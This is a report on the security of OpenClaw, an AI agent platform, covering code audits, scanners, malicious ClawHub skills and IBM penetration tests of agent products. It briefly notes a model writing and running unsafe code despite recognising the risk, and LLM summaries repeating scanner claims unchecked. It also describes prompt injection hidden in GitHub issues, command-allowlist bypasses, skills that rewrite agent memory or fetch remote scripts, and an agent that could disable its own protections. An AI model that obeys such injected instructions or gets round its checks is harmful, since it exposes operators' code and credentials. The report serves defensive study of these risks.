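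Finally, running tasks could keep access that someone had since revoked. A program that checks permissions only when a task starts will let the task continue even if the operator removes its owner's rights partway through. This matters little for a program that answers in a second, but an agent may work for hours, so it has to check again before each sensitive step.

The changes in version 2026.8.1 correspond closely to these causes, although OpenClaw does not attribute them to the audit in its release notes. An approval now applies only to the exact request, command, session and person it was given for. Removing a device cancels its old access. Before installing a plugin or contacting a network address, the program rechecks that the plugin or address is still the one it cleared.

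Work on revoked access continued in OpenClaw's next release, version 2026.8.2, the first to list a fix that applies changed workspace permissions to tasks already under way. The same fix keeps a session's limits on tools in place when its work moves to a cloud machine, a problem similar to that of permissions lost between steps. Either the audit had missed these cases or the maintainers found them while applying its findings to the rest of the program. Either way, repairing the reported flaws did not remove every flaw of the same type.

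### Who paid, and OpenAI's ties to the project

OpenAI set up Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits and supplies the models. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits for OpenAI's models, a week of a Trail of Bits engineer's time and, under some conditions, access to OpenAI's code-checking product, Codex Security. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any charge to the projects or give a figure for what Trail of Bits receives. OpenClaw's maintainers, who have no budget to pay researchers, presumably paid nothing for the review.

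OpenAI is also closely tied to OpenClaw. It employs Steinberger, who runs a team there called Claw Labs. He writes that OpenAI provides the project with computing for AI models and gave it Codex Security to find and fix flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to give the OpenClaw Foundation money and technical help.

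The company behind the audit programme supports the audited project, employs its founder and sells the models that helped with the search. It benefits if the audit finds many flaws, because that makes the models look capable, and if none of them is critical, because that makes OpenClaw look safe. Trail of Bits is a separate company with its own reputation to protect, and other engineers can test a reproduced flaw and its patch. The conflict of interest matters more for decisions that outsiders cannot easily check, such as which parts of the program to examine, which candidates to discard, and whether to rate a flaw's severity as high or medium.

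A second opinion would also be useful because the audit used OpenAI's Codex, and the maintainers use Codex Security to check changes before accepting them. If the underlying models tend to overlook some type of flaw, both checks may miss it. Human reviewers at Trail of Bits reduce this risk, but they spend much of their time judging what the models have found.

### AISLE's earlier findings

AISLE, a security company, had searched OpenClaw's code with a different AI system months earlier. Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, credits the system in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* with 15 of the 73 advisories that the project had published by mid-February 2026, after about two weeks of work. The count is the company's own, but the project's release notes support it on at least one point. In the notes, as copied in NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.1*, the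 project thanks a researcher whom Fort lists among AISLE's staff for a security fix to the Twitch channel.

Most of the 15 flaws let someone bypass a check on who may use the agent. The most severe, with a CVSS score of 9.4, was in the voice-call extension, which accepted callers whose number ended in the right digits and calls with no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. The Twitch channel had a list of permitted users but did not enforce it. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, checked display names against its list, so a stranger could get in by imitating a permitted user's name. Trail of Bits later found this kind of confusion over names to be common.

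Fort calls the system autonomous, but the advisories credit three AISLE employees as reporters or analysts. He does not say how many hours they spent or how many candidate flaws they rejected, and without the number of rejections, nobody can calculate the system's precision. The fifteen published advisories are good evidence that the system finds real flaws, but they do little to show that it could do so without people checking its output.

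The two sets of findings differ most in severity:

| Severity | AISLE, February 2026 | Trail of Bits, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 0 |
| High | 9 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 16 |
| Low | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 24 |

Fort writes that AISLE's findings lean towards the top of the severity scale. Two thirds of them were rated high or critical, but so were nearly two thirds of the findings his table credits to everyone else. High ratings were therefore common across OpenClaw's advisories in early 2026 and are little evidence about AISLE's system in particular.

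By September the share had fallen to 2 in 24. The most obvious explanation is that the program had improved, though stricter rating could produce the same drop, and the two teams may also have looked at different parts of the code. The change in the kind of flaw fits improvement. AISLE mostly found ways for strangers to reach the agent, while the recurring causes in the later audit mostly concern what happens after the program has accepted a request. But Trail of Bits' engineers reassess severity before reporting anything, and a similar review in Anthropic's programme lowered nearly half of the ratings. Re-rating both sets of flaws by the same rules would help to separate these explanations.

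### What a good result supports

An audit report shows only which flaws the reviewers found in one version of the software, in the parts they examined and the time they had, not how many flaws remain. Even if Trail of Bits engineers had found nothing in OpenClaw, the result would have been reassuring mainly about the parts they had examined most closely.

Patch the Planet's early results show that an audit can miss many problems. In the first week, engineers working on 19 projects filed 51 public issues and opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), of which maintainers accepted 37. Some of this work added tests and features rather than fixing security problems, but the engineers also found flaws in mature software, including eight in the Python networking library aiohttp that its maintainers fixed within hours of a private report.

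One maintainer wrote that the project had had a security audit the year before, and that countless people had since run AI tools on its code. Engineers in Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits chose this comment for its own publicity and does not name the project, and new code could account for some of the nine. But in another maintainer's project, some of the flaws were "quite long lived", and several audits and an extensive search with language models had missed them. Later reviews can find flaws that earlier ones missed because reviewers have limited time and different habits, and because the tools of 2026 can search in ways that were too expensive a year earlier. A first audit still removes real flaws, but a later one will probably find more.

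Auditors have little time relative to the size of OpenClaw. Patch the Planet normally assigns one engineer to a project for one week, although the review of OpenClaw may have lasted longer. By OpenClaw's count, version 2026.8.1 alone includes 17,675 pull requests and commits. An engineer reading all of them in a 40-hour week would have about eight seconds for each. Models can read much faster, but people still have to decide which parts deserve attention and whether each suspected vulnerability is real.

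### Why the result ages quickly

Version 2026.8.1, which contains the fixes from the audit, is also OpenClaw 2.0, the project's largest release to date. Operators who installed it also got thousands of other changes. ClawBeat lists the fixed versions but not the commit that the engineers reviewed, so readers cannot tell how much of the new code the audit covered. The long-term support release has the same fixes and probably fewer new features, which makes it the more cautious choice for an operator who wants to rely on the audit.

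The code has kept changing since. The project had more than 80,000 commits by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), or roughly 290 a day since it began. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* lists 784 pull requests in the release after 2.0, and its *v2026.9.1* lists another 1,186. Most of these changes are unrelated to security, but any of them could create a way to bypass an existing check.

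Developers can also deliberately change what an audited program allows. In version 2026.8.2, OpenClaw widened a default setting so that sessions outside a sandbox can work with other sessions of the same agent. In the release notes, the project advises operators who share an agent among several people to choose a narrower setting. For someone who relied on the earlier default, more of the agent's sessions could now reach one another, though this is not a flaw under the project's rules.

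Unchanged code can become unsafe when researchers find a flaw in a library it uses. The same release replaced an image-processing library because of vulnerabilities in its image decoding, but one optional plugin could still install an older, vulnerable copy. An audit of OpenClaw's own code might not have covered either problem.

An audit can produce tests and tools that remain useful after the flaws it found are fixed. A test that an engineer writes for a repaired permission check will fail if a later change breaks the check again. Patch the Planet also leaves projects with fuzzing tools, threat models and procedures for sorting reports, and OpenClaw runs automated security checks on new code before accepting it. These measures protect best against mistakes that somebody has already thought to test for, so a new feature with a new kind of permission still needs a new review.

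### The model and the installation

Code auditors examine what the program permits and can say little about which actions the language model will trigger. Engineers in Patch the Planet check their findings against each project's own threat model and documentation. If they followed OpenClaw's security policy, they would have excluded prompt injection that bypasses no control, so the absence of critical findings does not conflict with the project's critical rating for direct prompt injection. The audit still helps indirectly, because a manipulated model can do less when the permission checks around it work. But an operator could install every fix and still have an agent that acts on an instruction hidden in an e-mail. In November, two months after the audit results appeared, Perry (2026) was still warning companies about the program in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for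 security teams*.

An audit also provides little information about the security of any particular installation. SecurityWeek reported in February that many people were still running old versions even though fixes were available, and that many others had configured the program unsafely. A better audit would not help either group until they updated or changed their settings.

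## Automated scanning of code and skills

A scanner is a program that searches software for signs of vulnerabilities and lists each one as a finding, usually with a location and a severity. Scanning costs much less than an audit, so developers can repeat it after every change. OpenClaw's maintainers run the scanners CodeQL and Semgrep on new code, in addition to Codex Security. Scanners also check the skills on ClawHub, which are too numerous for any team of engineers to read. A finding is only a possible vulnerability until someone confirms it, and the most widely repeated figure about OpenClaw's security is a count of unconfirmed findings.

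### Pattern matching

The simplest scanners compare code with a library of known bad patterns. Semgrep has rules for dangerous code, such as code that builds a system command from text it has received. Gitleaks searches for strings that look like passwords or API keys, the codes that let a program use an outside service. According to *Argus Security*, devatsecure's documentation for a product that combines these tools, TruffleHog can also try a suspected key on its service to separate working keys from expired or invented ones.

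Pattern matching is fast and finds a known mistake wherever a developer repeats it. But each rule checks a small piece of text without regard to its purpose, so a fake key in a test file looks the same as a real one published by accident. The technique is also poor at finding OpenClaw's typical flaw, a missing permission check, because there is no suspicious text to match.

### Following data from source to sink

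Data-flow analysis tracks how data move through a program's code. The analyst first defines sources, where untrusted data enter the program, and sinks, where those data could do harm. The scanner marks data from each source as tainted and follows them through assignments and function calls. If tainted data can reach a sink without passing a suitable check, the scanner reports the whole path.

Suppose an agent has a tool that downloads an image from an address in the model's tool call. The address is the source and the network request is the sink. If no code in between rejects private addresses, someone who manipulates the model can make the program contact an internal service that outsiders cannot reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A simple pattern rule would have to flag every network request, while data-flow analysis can pick out those whose address an outsider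 can influence.

Endor Labs, a security company, used a scanner of this type on OpenClaw in February 2026. According to a press article reposted on longform.social, its engine keeps track of data through many transformations, starting from web parameters, configuration values and replies from outside services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists these results, all of which the maintainers had patched:

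| Flaw | Severity | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| SSRF in the Gateway tool | High | 7.6 |
| SSRF in the image tool | High | 7.6 |
| Missing authentication for Telnyx webhooks | High | 7.5 |
| Path traversal in browser uploads | High | None assigned |
| SSRF in Urbit authentication | Moderate | 6.5 |
| Bypass of Twilio webhook authentication | Moderate | 6.5 |

A webhook is a message an outside service sends when something happens, such as a phone company reporting an incoming call. If the program does not verify the sender, anyone can forge one. In path traversal, a crafted file name leads the program outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. The engine also found a seventh flaw, another path traversal, in a tool that applies patches to files. *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026) describes validating each of the seven with a working exploit, which makes these results much stronger evidence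 than a scanner's raw output.

Endor Labs concluded that traditional scanners, designed for web applications, cannot find problems in how a model's output flows to its tools. The company sells an alternative to these scanners, and its findings only partly support the claim. Forged webhooks are an old problem in web applications, so a conventional scanner might have found the two webhook flaws. The flaws in OpenClaw's tools fit the claim better because a model can supply the tools' parameters. A fair test would run both types of scanner on the same version of the code, but Infosecurity Magazine mentions no such comparison.

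*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software layer around the model, offers some support from outside the company. It explains that existing data-flow tools for JavaScript and TypeScript typically follow web requests into database queries, shell commands and redirects. An agent needs a different list of sources and sinks that includes prompts, model output and tools. On this account, conventional scanners miss paths through an agent mainly because their lists lack these entries, which developers can add. But the paper also warns that source code alone does not contain all the information an accurate audit needs.

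Scanners still cannot trace data through the model itself. They can follow a value through an ordinary function because the code determines the output, but no code shows which sentence of a web page will end up in a tool call. The analyst has to decide in advance how to treat everything the model produces. A scanner that treats it as safe will miss the SSRF in the image example, while one that treats it as untrusted will report nearly every powerful tool, including those that exist to run commands.

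*Agent Audit* (2026), by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, describes a scanner built for agents that analyses Python code and configuration files, including those for MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models. *Auditable Agents* (2026), by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, who include the scanner's developers, reports its results for six open-source projects, including OpenHands. The scanner produced 617 findings, 64 per cent of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 findings were in its highest confidence tier. The paper calls the result a conservative lower bound, but the findings are unconfirmed, so they could also overstate the number of problems.

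The scanner's own paper also reports recall three to four times that of general-purpose tools on a set of known agent vulnerabilities. The comparison still needs to be repeated independently, but it suggests that rules written for agents find problems that general rules miss.

### Dependencies and container images

Much of a program's code comes from libraries that other people maintain. A dependency scanner such as Trivy reads the list of libraries and versions and looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities. It can also scan a container image, which packages a program with the system files it needs, so the image may contain vulnerable components that do not appear in the program's own list.

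This method is good at finding vulnerable versions, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code. A flaw in how a library decodes one image format does no harm in a program that never opens files in that format. Argus can read VEX documents, in which maintainers state whether a known flaw affects their product, and it can add scores that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. Both help developers decide what to fix first.

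Operators can check OpenClaw itself in the same way, by comparing the installed version with published advisories. The results depend on the scanner's database. Some of Endor Labs' findings had no CVE number when Infosecurity Magazine reported them, so a scanner limited to CVE records would have missed them then.

Using fewer libraries also reduces the problem. OpenClaw's maintainers moved functions from the core program into plugins, so the core needs fewer libraries. An operator who installs many plugins presumably adds many of the removed libraries back.

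### Fuzzing and generated tests

Unlike the other techniques, fuzzing runs the program. It suits code with a precise input format, such as the parts of an agent that unpack archives or read messages from a channel.

Fuzzing the whole agent is harder because a language model sits between the input and the code under test. Random characters will rarely lead the model to call the right tool with the right parameters, so the fuzzer has to generate plausible requests. Each attempt may need a model call, which takes time and costs money, and the same request may produce a different action on the next run. Sending a private file to a stranger does not crash the agent, so the fuzzer has to detect such leaks by checking whether planted data reached somewhere it should not have.

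*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) addresses the automatic detection of data-flow flaws in agents. A newer system, *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines code analysis with generated conversations. It first maps an agent's components and built-in defences as a graph, which it uses to find possible attack paths. For each path, it writes a hostile input and places it in a realistic conversation of several turns. It then runs the agent and checks whether the suspected violation occurs.

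The system found 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used agent applications and triggered each one in a running agent. This rules out the most common false positive, a code path that nobody can use. Maintainers could still reject some of the 44 if their security policy permits the behaviour. The result also doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

### The report of 512 vulnerabilities

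Kaspersky wrote in early 2026 that a security audit had identified 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical, but did not name the auditor. centminmod's *Explain OpenClaw*, an AI-assisted guide to the program, traces the figure to GitHub issue 1796, filed in January 2026 when the project was still called Clawdbot. The figure came from an automated report by Argus 1.0.15, which combined four scanners with analysis by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

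Of the 512 findings, centminmod attributed 255 to Gitleaks, 190 to Semgrep, 20 to Trivy and 8 to TruffleHog. The other 39 may have come from the language model. The Gitleaks findings, about half of the total, were strings that looked like secret keys, and most turned out to be test data, random identifiers or encoded text. Semgrep flagged harmless connections within the same machine and passages in the changelog. Trivy's findings were known flaws in indirect dependencies, which are a matter of routine maintenance. TruffleHog confirmed none of its suspected leaks.

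The guide compares the eight critical claims with the source code and concludes that none was a vulnerability:

- Four were wrong. One of them alleged that two processes could refresh the same login token at once and interfere with each other, but the program locks the token's file until it has saved the new one.
- Three described deliberate choices, such as storing login tokens unencrypted in files that only the owner's account can read.
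- One described a way to switch off the signature check on webhooks. The switch exists, but it is for developers and is off by default.

According to centminmod, Steinberger reviewed the report and came to much the same view, calling some items "accurate but by design" and others "incorrect or overstated". The issue was closed.

Neither reviewer is ideal, because Steinberger was defending his own program and centminmod's guide builds on summaries by several language models. The guide also rejects a claim about path traversal partly because the program converts file paths to a standard form, but this alone does not keep a path inside the permitted folder. The better argument is that the identifiers in those paths come from the operator's settings, not from outsiders. Still, the guide cites the exact files and lines for its verdicts, so readers can check them.

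One model's summary presented all eight critical claims as true, and another's did the same for the claim about login tokens. Both models appear to have repeated the report without checking the code. A second model is useful for sorting a scanner's findings only if it examines the program itself rather than relying on the scanner's description. Devatsecure states that Argus now removes 60 to 70 per cent of false positives. If that is right, 150 to 200 of every 500 false positives would still reach the maintainers.

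OpenClaw still had security flaws in January. The guide separately lists five official advisories for flaws fixed that month, four rated high. One flaw let an attacker steal the Gateway's access token if the owner clicked a crafted link. People who relied on the eight critical claims would have focused on the wrong parts of the program.

A finding can matter to an operator even if the maintainers were right to close it. File permissions keep other accounts from reading the stored login tokens, but malware running under the owner's account can still read them. Attackers soon distributed such malware through skills.

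### The agent-audit scan of OpenClaw

Nian and colleagues also scanned OpenClaw itself, using a later version of their tool, agent-audit 0.18.2. The tool produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them (90.4 per cent) as likely false positives. Most of the 615 concerned extension privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose. Of the remaining 65, the tool automatically labelled 31 as confirmed and set aside 34 for manual review.

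"Confirmed" means less here than in an audit, where an engineer has triggered the flaw. Of the 65 findings, 58 concerned credentials, including direct access to the macOS password store and a setting that allows administrator commands without a password. Nian and colleagues attribute these to OpenClaw's design as an assistant that uses the system's stored credentials, so the maintainers would probably reject many of them. The other seven concerned code execution, mostly extensions that start programs outside a sandbox.

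The 615 discarded findings may not all be harmless either. A rule that dismisses all findings about extension privileges would also dismiss a case where someone mistakenly gave an extension more access than it needs. The scan may also have covered OpenClaw unevenly. *Agent Audit* describes an analysis of Python code, while the OpenClaw source files that centminmod cites are in TypeScript. The tool could not have followed data through most of the Gateway unless later versions added full support for TypeScript.

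Two findings about skills matter more than the totals. One skill included instructions to change the agent's long-term memory file, so a malicious version could influence later sessions. Another included instructions to download a script from an outside server and run it immediately, which would let whoever controls that server choose what runs on the operator's machine.

### Malicious skills and the ClawHavoc campaign

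When OpenClaw became popular, anyone with a GitHub account that met a minimum age could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *Known Vulnerabilities* on ClawDocs, an unofficial reference site. Attackers took advantage of this within days.

flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat* reports that 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi Security's early audit belonged to one coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc, which disguised malware as useful tools. The malware, Atomic Stealer, collects passwords and other credentials from Macs.

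Kaspersky describes what was probably the same wave. Between 27 January and 1 February, attackers published more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. The skills posed as trading bots, financial assistants and content services, with extensive documentation to make them look legitimate. The documentation told users to install a supposedly necessary helper called AuthTool. Those who followed the installation guide ran malware that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials.

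This method is hard for a scanner that looks for malicious files to detect, because the skill can consist mostly of harmless text, with the malware stored elsewhere. Requests to install a helper program are also common in legitimate documentation.

### What the marketplace scans counted

Several companies and projects scanned the marketplace in early 2026 and reported very different shares. The results for Koi Security, Bitdefender, Snyk and ClawSecure come from summaries by flyingpenguin and ClawDocs, while ClawAudit (2026) published its own. Sample sizes marked "about" in the table were calculated from the reported share.

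| Scan | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| Bitdefender | About 4,500 | Skills with malicious content | Nearly 900 (about 20%) |
| Snyk | About 4,000 | Skills that leak credentials | 283 (7.1%) |
| ClawAudit | 19,461 | "Dangerous" skills | 1,555 (8%) |
| ClawAudit | 19,461 | Skills that can access credentials | 3,326 (17%) |
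| ClawSecure | The most popular skills | Skills with vulnerabilities | 41% |

The results differ mainly because the scans counted different things. A malicious skill is an attack on its user. Snyk's 283 include functional skills whose authors were careless, for example by having the agent pass an API key through the model's context, from which it can end up in logs. A skill that can access credentials may be legitimate, since one that reads a mailbox, for example, needs the password. ClawSecure counted vulnerabilities, which an honest author can create by accident, and scanned only popular skills.

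The samples also came from different moments in the marketplace's rapid growth. A single attacker can greatly change the result. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi Security would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2 per cent. A scan shortly after ClawHub removed the campaign could have found a tiny share of malicious skills even if the marketplace's vetting had not improved.

Even a single scanner's figures can depend on unstated definitions, so anyone quoting them needs to know which definition applies. ClawAudit counted 1,555 dangerous skills in posts of 7 and 16 March but 2,748 in a post of 13 March. It also found credential-theft patterns in 1,909 skills, so at least 354 of those were not among the 1,555 it classed as dangerous, though there may be good reasons for this.

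Koi Security, Bitdefender and Snyk sell security products, and ClawAudit promotes its own scanner, so all four benefit from attention to dangerous skills. Their findings can still be correct, and ClawHavoc was a real malware campaign. But they have a reason to publicise the broadest count, so a named campaign with identified malware is better evidence than a percentage of skills flagged.

Zheng and colleagues found low agreement among three scanners, which supports the same conclusion. If scanners flag mostly different skills, the share flagged depends heavily on which scanner is used.

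### Why most flagged skills can be harmless

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 2 per cent of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 180 malicious skills and 490 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
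|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The scanner flags 670 skills, of which 180 are malicious, so its precision is only 27 per cent, although its recall is 90 per cent. Harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Precision also changes with the share of skills that are malicious. If moderators reduced that share to 0.2 per cent, the same scanner would catch 18 malicious skills and wrongly flag 499 harmless ones, for a precision of about 3 per cent. Its warnings would be almost useless to users, although the scanner would be no worse and the marketplace much safer.

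The share of skills flagged is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are malicious. The two are related as follows:

share flagged = (recall × malicious share) + (false-alarm rate × harmless share)

If a scanner with the error rates in this example flagged 8 per cent of a marketplace, the malicious share would be about 3.5 per cent. If its false-alarm rate were 8 per cent, the same result could occur with no malicious skills in the marketplace. Readers cannot tell these cases apart unless the scanner's error rates have been measured.

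Measuring the false-alarm rate is difficult too. Joshua Waldrep of PipeLab argues, as summarised by tl;dr sec, that the rate is meaningless if the harmless test cases never look like attacks. A scanner may correctly pass a thousand recipe and calendar skills, then flag every skill that teaches users about prompt injection because those skills quote hostile instructions. Developers should test scanners on harmless skills that handle passwords, run commands or discuss attacks.

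### What ClawHub checks

ClawHub has tightened its rules since the first campaign. OpenClaw Hunt, an unofficial site, reports that publishers now need a verified GitHub account and that ClawHub checks skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. VirusTotal scanning works best on malware that antivirus companies already know.

ClawHub also has its own reviewer, ClawScan. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026) shows ClawScan's verdict on a skill that helps operators check their installations. ClawScan examined the skill's instructions, metadata and installation details, and signals from other automatic checks. It passed the skill because the skill's functions fit its stated purpose, but published three warnings, including one that the collected diagnostics could reveal details of the operator's network. ClawScan does not run the skills it reviews, so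 it cannot observe behaviour that appears only during use.

According to skills.sh's *clawdbot-self-security-audit* (2026), a similar self-checking skill did worse with Snyk's scanner, which rated it high risk because its instructions would have the agent display secret values, including the Gateway's token. The two scanners assessed different skills, so their results don't directly conflict. But Snyk's rating shows that a skill meant to improve security can still be unsafe, and that the reason for a result is more useful than a bare "pass" or "fail".

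False alarms create a lot of work at ClawHub. In one month in spring 2026, its team closed more than 700 moderation issues, according to Steinberger's post on OpenClaw's blog. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The post does not give the number of skills the check flagged correctly, so these figures are not enough to calculate the check's precision.

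### Instructions and later updates

A skill's instructions are harder to scan than its code because ordinary language has no fixed set of dangerous expressions. An attacker who wants a file sent to an outside server can describe the transfer as a backup, a diagnostic report or a licence check. A rule that blocks one of these wordings will miss the others, and broadening it to cover them all will make it flag many harmless skills.

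Scanners that use a language model can compare the meaning of a skill's text with the skill's stated purpose. This helps detect malicious instructions that have been reworded, but hostile text can mislead the scanner's model too. The effect of an instruction also depends on the installation, which a scanner that examines only the skill cannot take into account. For example, a request to summarise recent documents and post the result to a channel is harmless if the documents are public, but it discloses secrets if they are contracts and strangers can read the channel.

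A scan covers only one version of a skill. An author can publish a harmless version first and a malicious one after the skill has gained users, and an attacker who takes over an honest author's account can also publish a malicious update. ClawHub can reduce this risk by scanning every update before releasing it, and operators can reduce it by staying on a version they have reviewed.

Neither measure helps when a skill fetches instructions or code from an outside server each time it runs, because its effect can change while its files on ClawHub stay the same. The safest response is to refuse such skills or to require that the downloaded file match a fingerprint recorded during the review.

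The copy of a skill on the operator's machine can also change. OpenClaw can rewrite its own skill files, so a manipulated agent might add a hostile instruction to a skill that had passed every check. A marketplace scan cannot detect this change, but operators can by comparing the installed files with the reviewed version.

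## Penetration tests, configuration checks and internet-wide scans

Apart from the code, an installation's security depends largely on the operator's settings, the accounts the agent can use and the network around it. In a penetration test, security engineers try to break into one running system, with the owner's permission, to see how far an attacker could get. A configuration check compares an installation's settings with a list of known mistakes. An internet-wide scan briefly contacts every public address to find installations that strangers can reach.

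### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of IBM Research's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. Neither product was self-hosted open-source software, so the tests don't provide direct evidence about OpenClaw's code. They are still useful because both products gave a language model tools much like OpenClaw's, and because the testers asked the developers afterwards which protections they had relied on.

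The first product was an assistant for software projects on GitHub. When a developer tagged an issue (a bug report or request), the assistant read the issue and its comments, searched a copy of the project's code for the cause and posted a suggested fix. If the developer had enabled editing, it also wrote the change. The testers received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack. Eykholt and colleagues write that this knowledge only saved time, because a determined attacker could have inferred much the same from the assistant's behaviour.

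The testers considered two kinds of attacker, a contributor and an owner. A contributor could read a project and file issues but not change its code, and had to wait for a developer to tag the issue, which the developer might do in good faith. An owner could also change the code of a project connected to the assistant. The contributor's limited access was enough to cause serious damage.

If an issue described an error that did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore report an invented error and get the assistant to edit its working copy of the code to match, which distorted the fix it recommended. The testers used ordinary text formatting to hide such instructions from developers, who saw a harmless issue while the assistant received the full text. The assistant also gave detailed replies when an attempt failed, so attackers could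 practise on their own project before targeting a more valuable one.

The testers also attacked the machines that ran the assistant. The assistant could use only commands on a permitted list, but some of those commands have little-known features that start other programs. The testers used these features to run code of their choice and connect to an outside server. The assistant's container was poorly isolated and could reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects, so a hidden instruction in one project's issue could expose another project's private code.

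The second product was a platform on which customers built and published their own agents. The assumed attacker was an ordinary user. The testers checked whether a malicious agent's code could reach anything outside that agent's scope. They did not count the ability to create such an agent as a flaw, because customers were allowed to run Python code on the platform.

Eykholt and colleagues found a container with unrestricted outgoing connections and few limits on which operating system functions programs could call. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and some files survived from one container to the next, so one customer might have read another's files. They write that what was left in the container could help an attacker get further into the network, but they do not report having done so themselves. The language model recognised the code for an outside connection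 as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their own tools without involving the model.

### What the developers had assumed

The GitHub assistant's developers had treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards, even though the person applying it could not see the hidden text. Each OpenClaw approval now applies to one exact command, but an operator who has turned approvals on still sees only the command and may not know that a stranger's e-mail prompted it.

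The same developers had checked commands by matching their text against permitted and forbidden patterns. If a command matched the permitted list, the program skipped the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. Of the failures found, this one carries over most directly to OpenClaw. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes a related flaw there, CVE-2026-44115, in which a command looked safe when the program checked it but revealed stored keys when the operating system's shell interpreted it. The maintainers fixed it in April 2026.

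The third assumption was that the existing cloud systems were secure because they had hosted ordinary applications. Their monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. A company that runs OpenClaw inside its own network could have the same problem, and a home server probably has no such monitoring.

Eykholt and colleagues also analysed OpenClaw's design and code as of February 2026, but did not describe a penetration test of a running installation. They found that OpenClaw depends heavily on lists of permitted people, devices, plugins and tools. An operator can set rules for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated precedence rules decide which applies. Operators can easily write a policy they did not intend.

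A more basic problem was that, without a sandbox, an injected instruction could in theory make the agent rewrite its own configuration or code and turn off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as a consequence of letting an agent act as its user, so they do not expect a patch to remove it. They also found a conventional bug that could let leftover containers exhaust the machine's resources.

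Operators can run small tests such as these on their own installations. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes one from the security company Bitsight. He asked his own agent for its configuration file, which did not contain the secret key for the model provider. When he then asked for the key, the agent searched configuration files and environment variables until it found the key. The test did not exploit a flaw in the code, and anyone the agent accepts as its owner could make the same request.

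### The built-in audit command

Few home users will pay for a penetration test, but all of them can run OpenClaw's audit command. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the normal mode reads the settings and file permissions without changing anything or starting the installed plugins. Its warnings cover these areas, among others:

- **Conversations.** The command looks for direct messages from several people in one session, and for signs that people who may not trust each other share an agent.
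- **Network access.** It reports a Gateway that accepts requests without a password or token, and one that a badly configured proxy could mislead about where a request came from.
- **Webhooks.** It reports a secret that is too short or that the operator has also used for the Gateway.
- **Tools.** It warns if anyone in an open chat can reach tools for files or commands without a sandbox in between.
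- **Add-ons and senders.** It looks for plugins without a fixed version, and for lists of permitted senders that rely on names people can change. That second weakness is the one AISLE found in the Nextcloud Talk adapter.

The most valuable checks may be those for settings that only look protective. An agent that can run commands outside a sandbox can still write files, even if the operator has disabled its tools for writing and editing them to make it read-only. The audit command warns about this, and about a sandbox that has been configured but left off.

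The deep mode adds a live check of the running Gateway and any checks that plugins supply. In the version centminmod describes, the command tries to connect to the Gateway and tests the login procedure. *Security Audit Command Reference*, a set of unofficial notes on the command, adds that the deep mode scans the code of installed plugins and skills for unsafe patterns. Neither mode searches OpenClaw's own code for vulnerabilities.

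A fix option repairs some of the problems. It restricts access to a list if anyone in a group chat can use the agent, and it tightens permissions on files that hold settings and credentials. It does not replace passwords or keys, turn off tools, remove plugins or skills, or change the Gateway's network exposure. An open Gateway would therefore stay open after a successful run, although the report would still list the problem. According to centminmod, the repairs run before the audit, so operators who want a full list of the original problems need to run the command without the fix option first.

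Operators can also hide findings they have decided to accept. A notice that some findings are hidden always remains, which is a sensible precaution because the agent may also be able to change the list of hidden findings. OpenClaw applies its ordinary approval rules to such changes, and in the default set-up for a single operator, those rules let commands run without asking for approval.

SecurityWeek reported in February 2026 on the debut of SecureClaw, an open-source security tool for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's built-in checking command follows the project's own trust model, so a second checker is most useful if it makes different assumptions. A stricter tool, for example, could also report risks that the project accepts. But a second tool that reads the same settings will miss many of the same problems.

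### What a configuration check cannot see

A rule can detect that two settings contradict each other, but not that both differ from what the operator wanted. If the owner of a home server means to approve her brother's Telegram account but approves a stranger's by mistake, her settings are still valid and the audit finds nothing wrong. Eykholt and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw's policies in general, since this kind of error is a difference between the written policy and the intention behind it.

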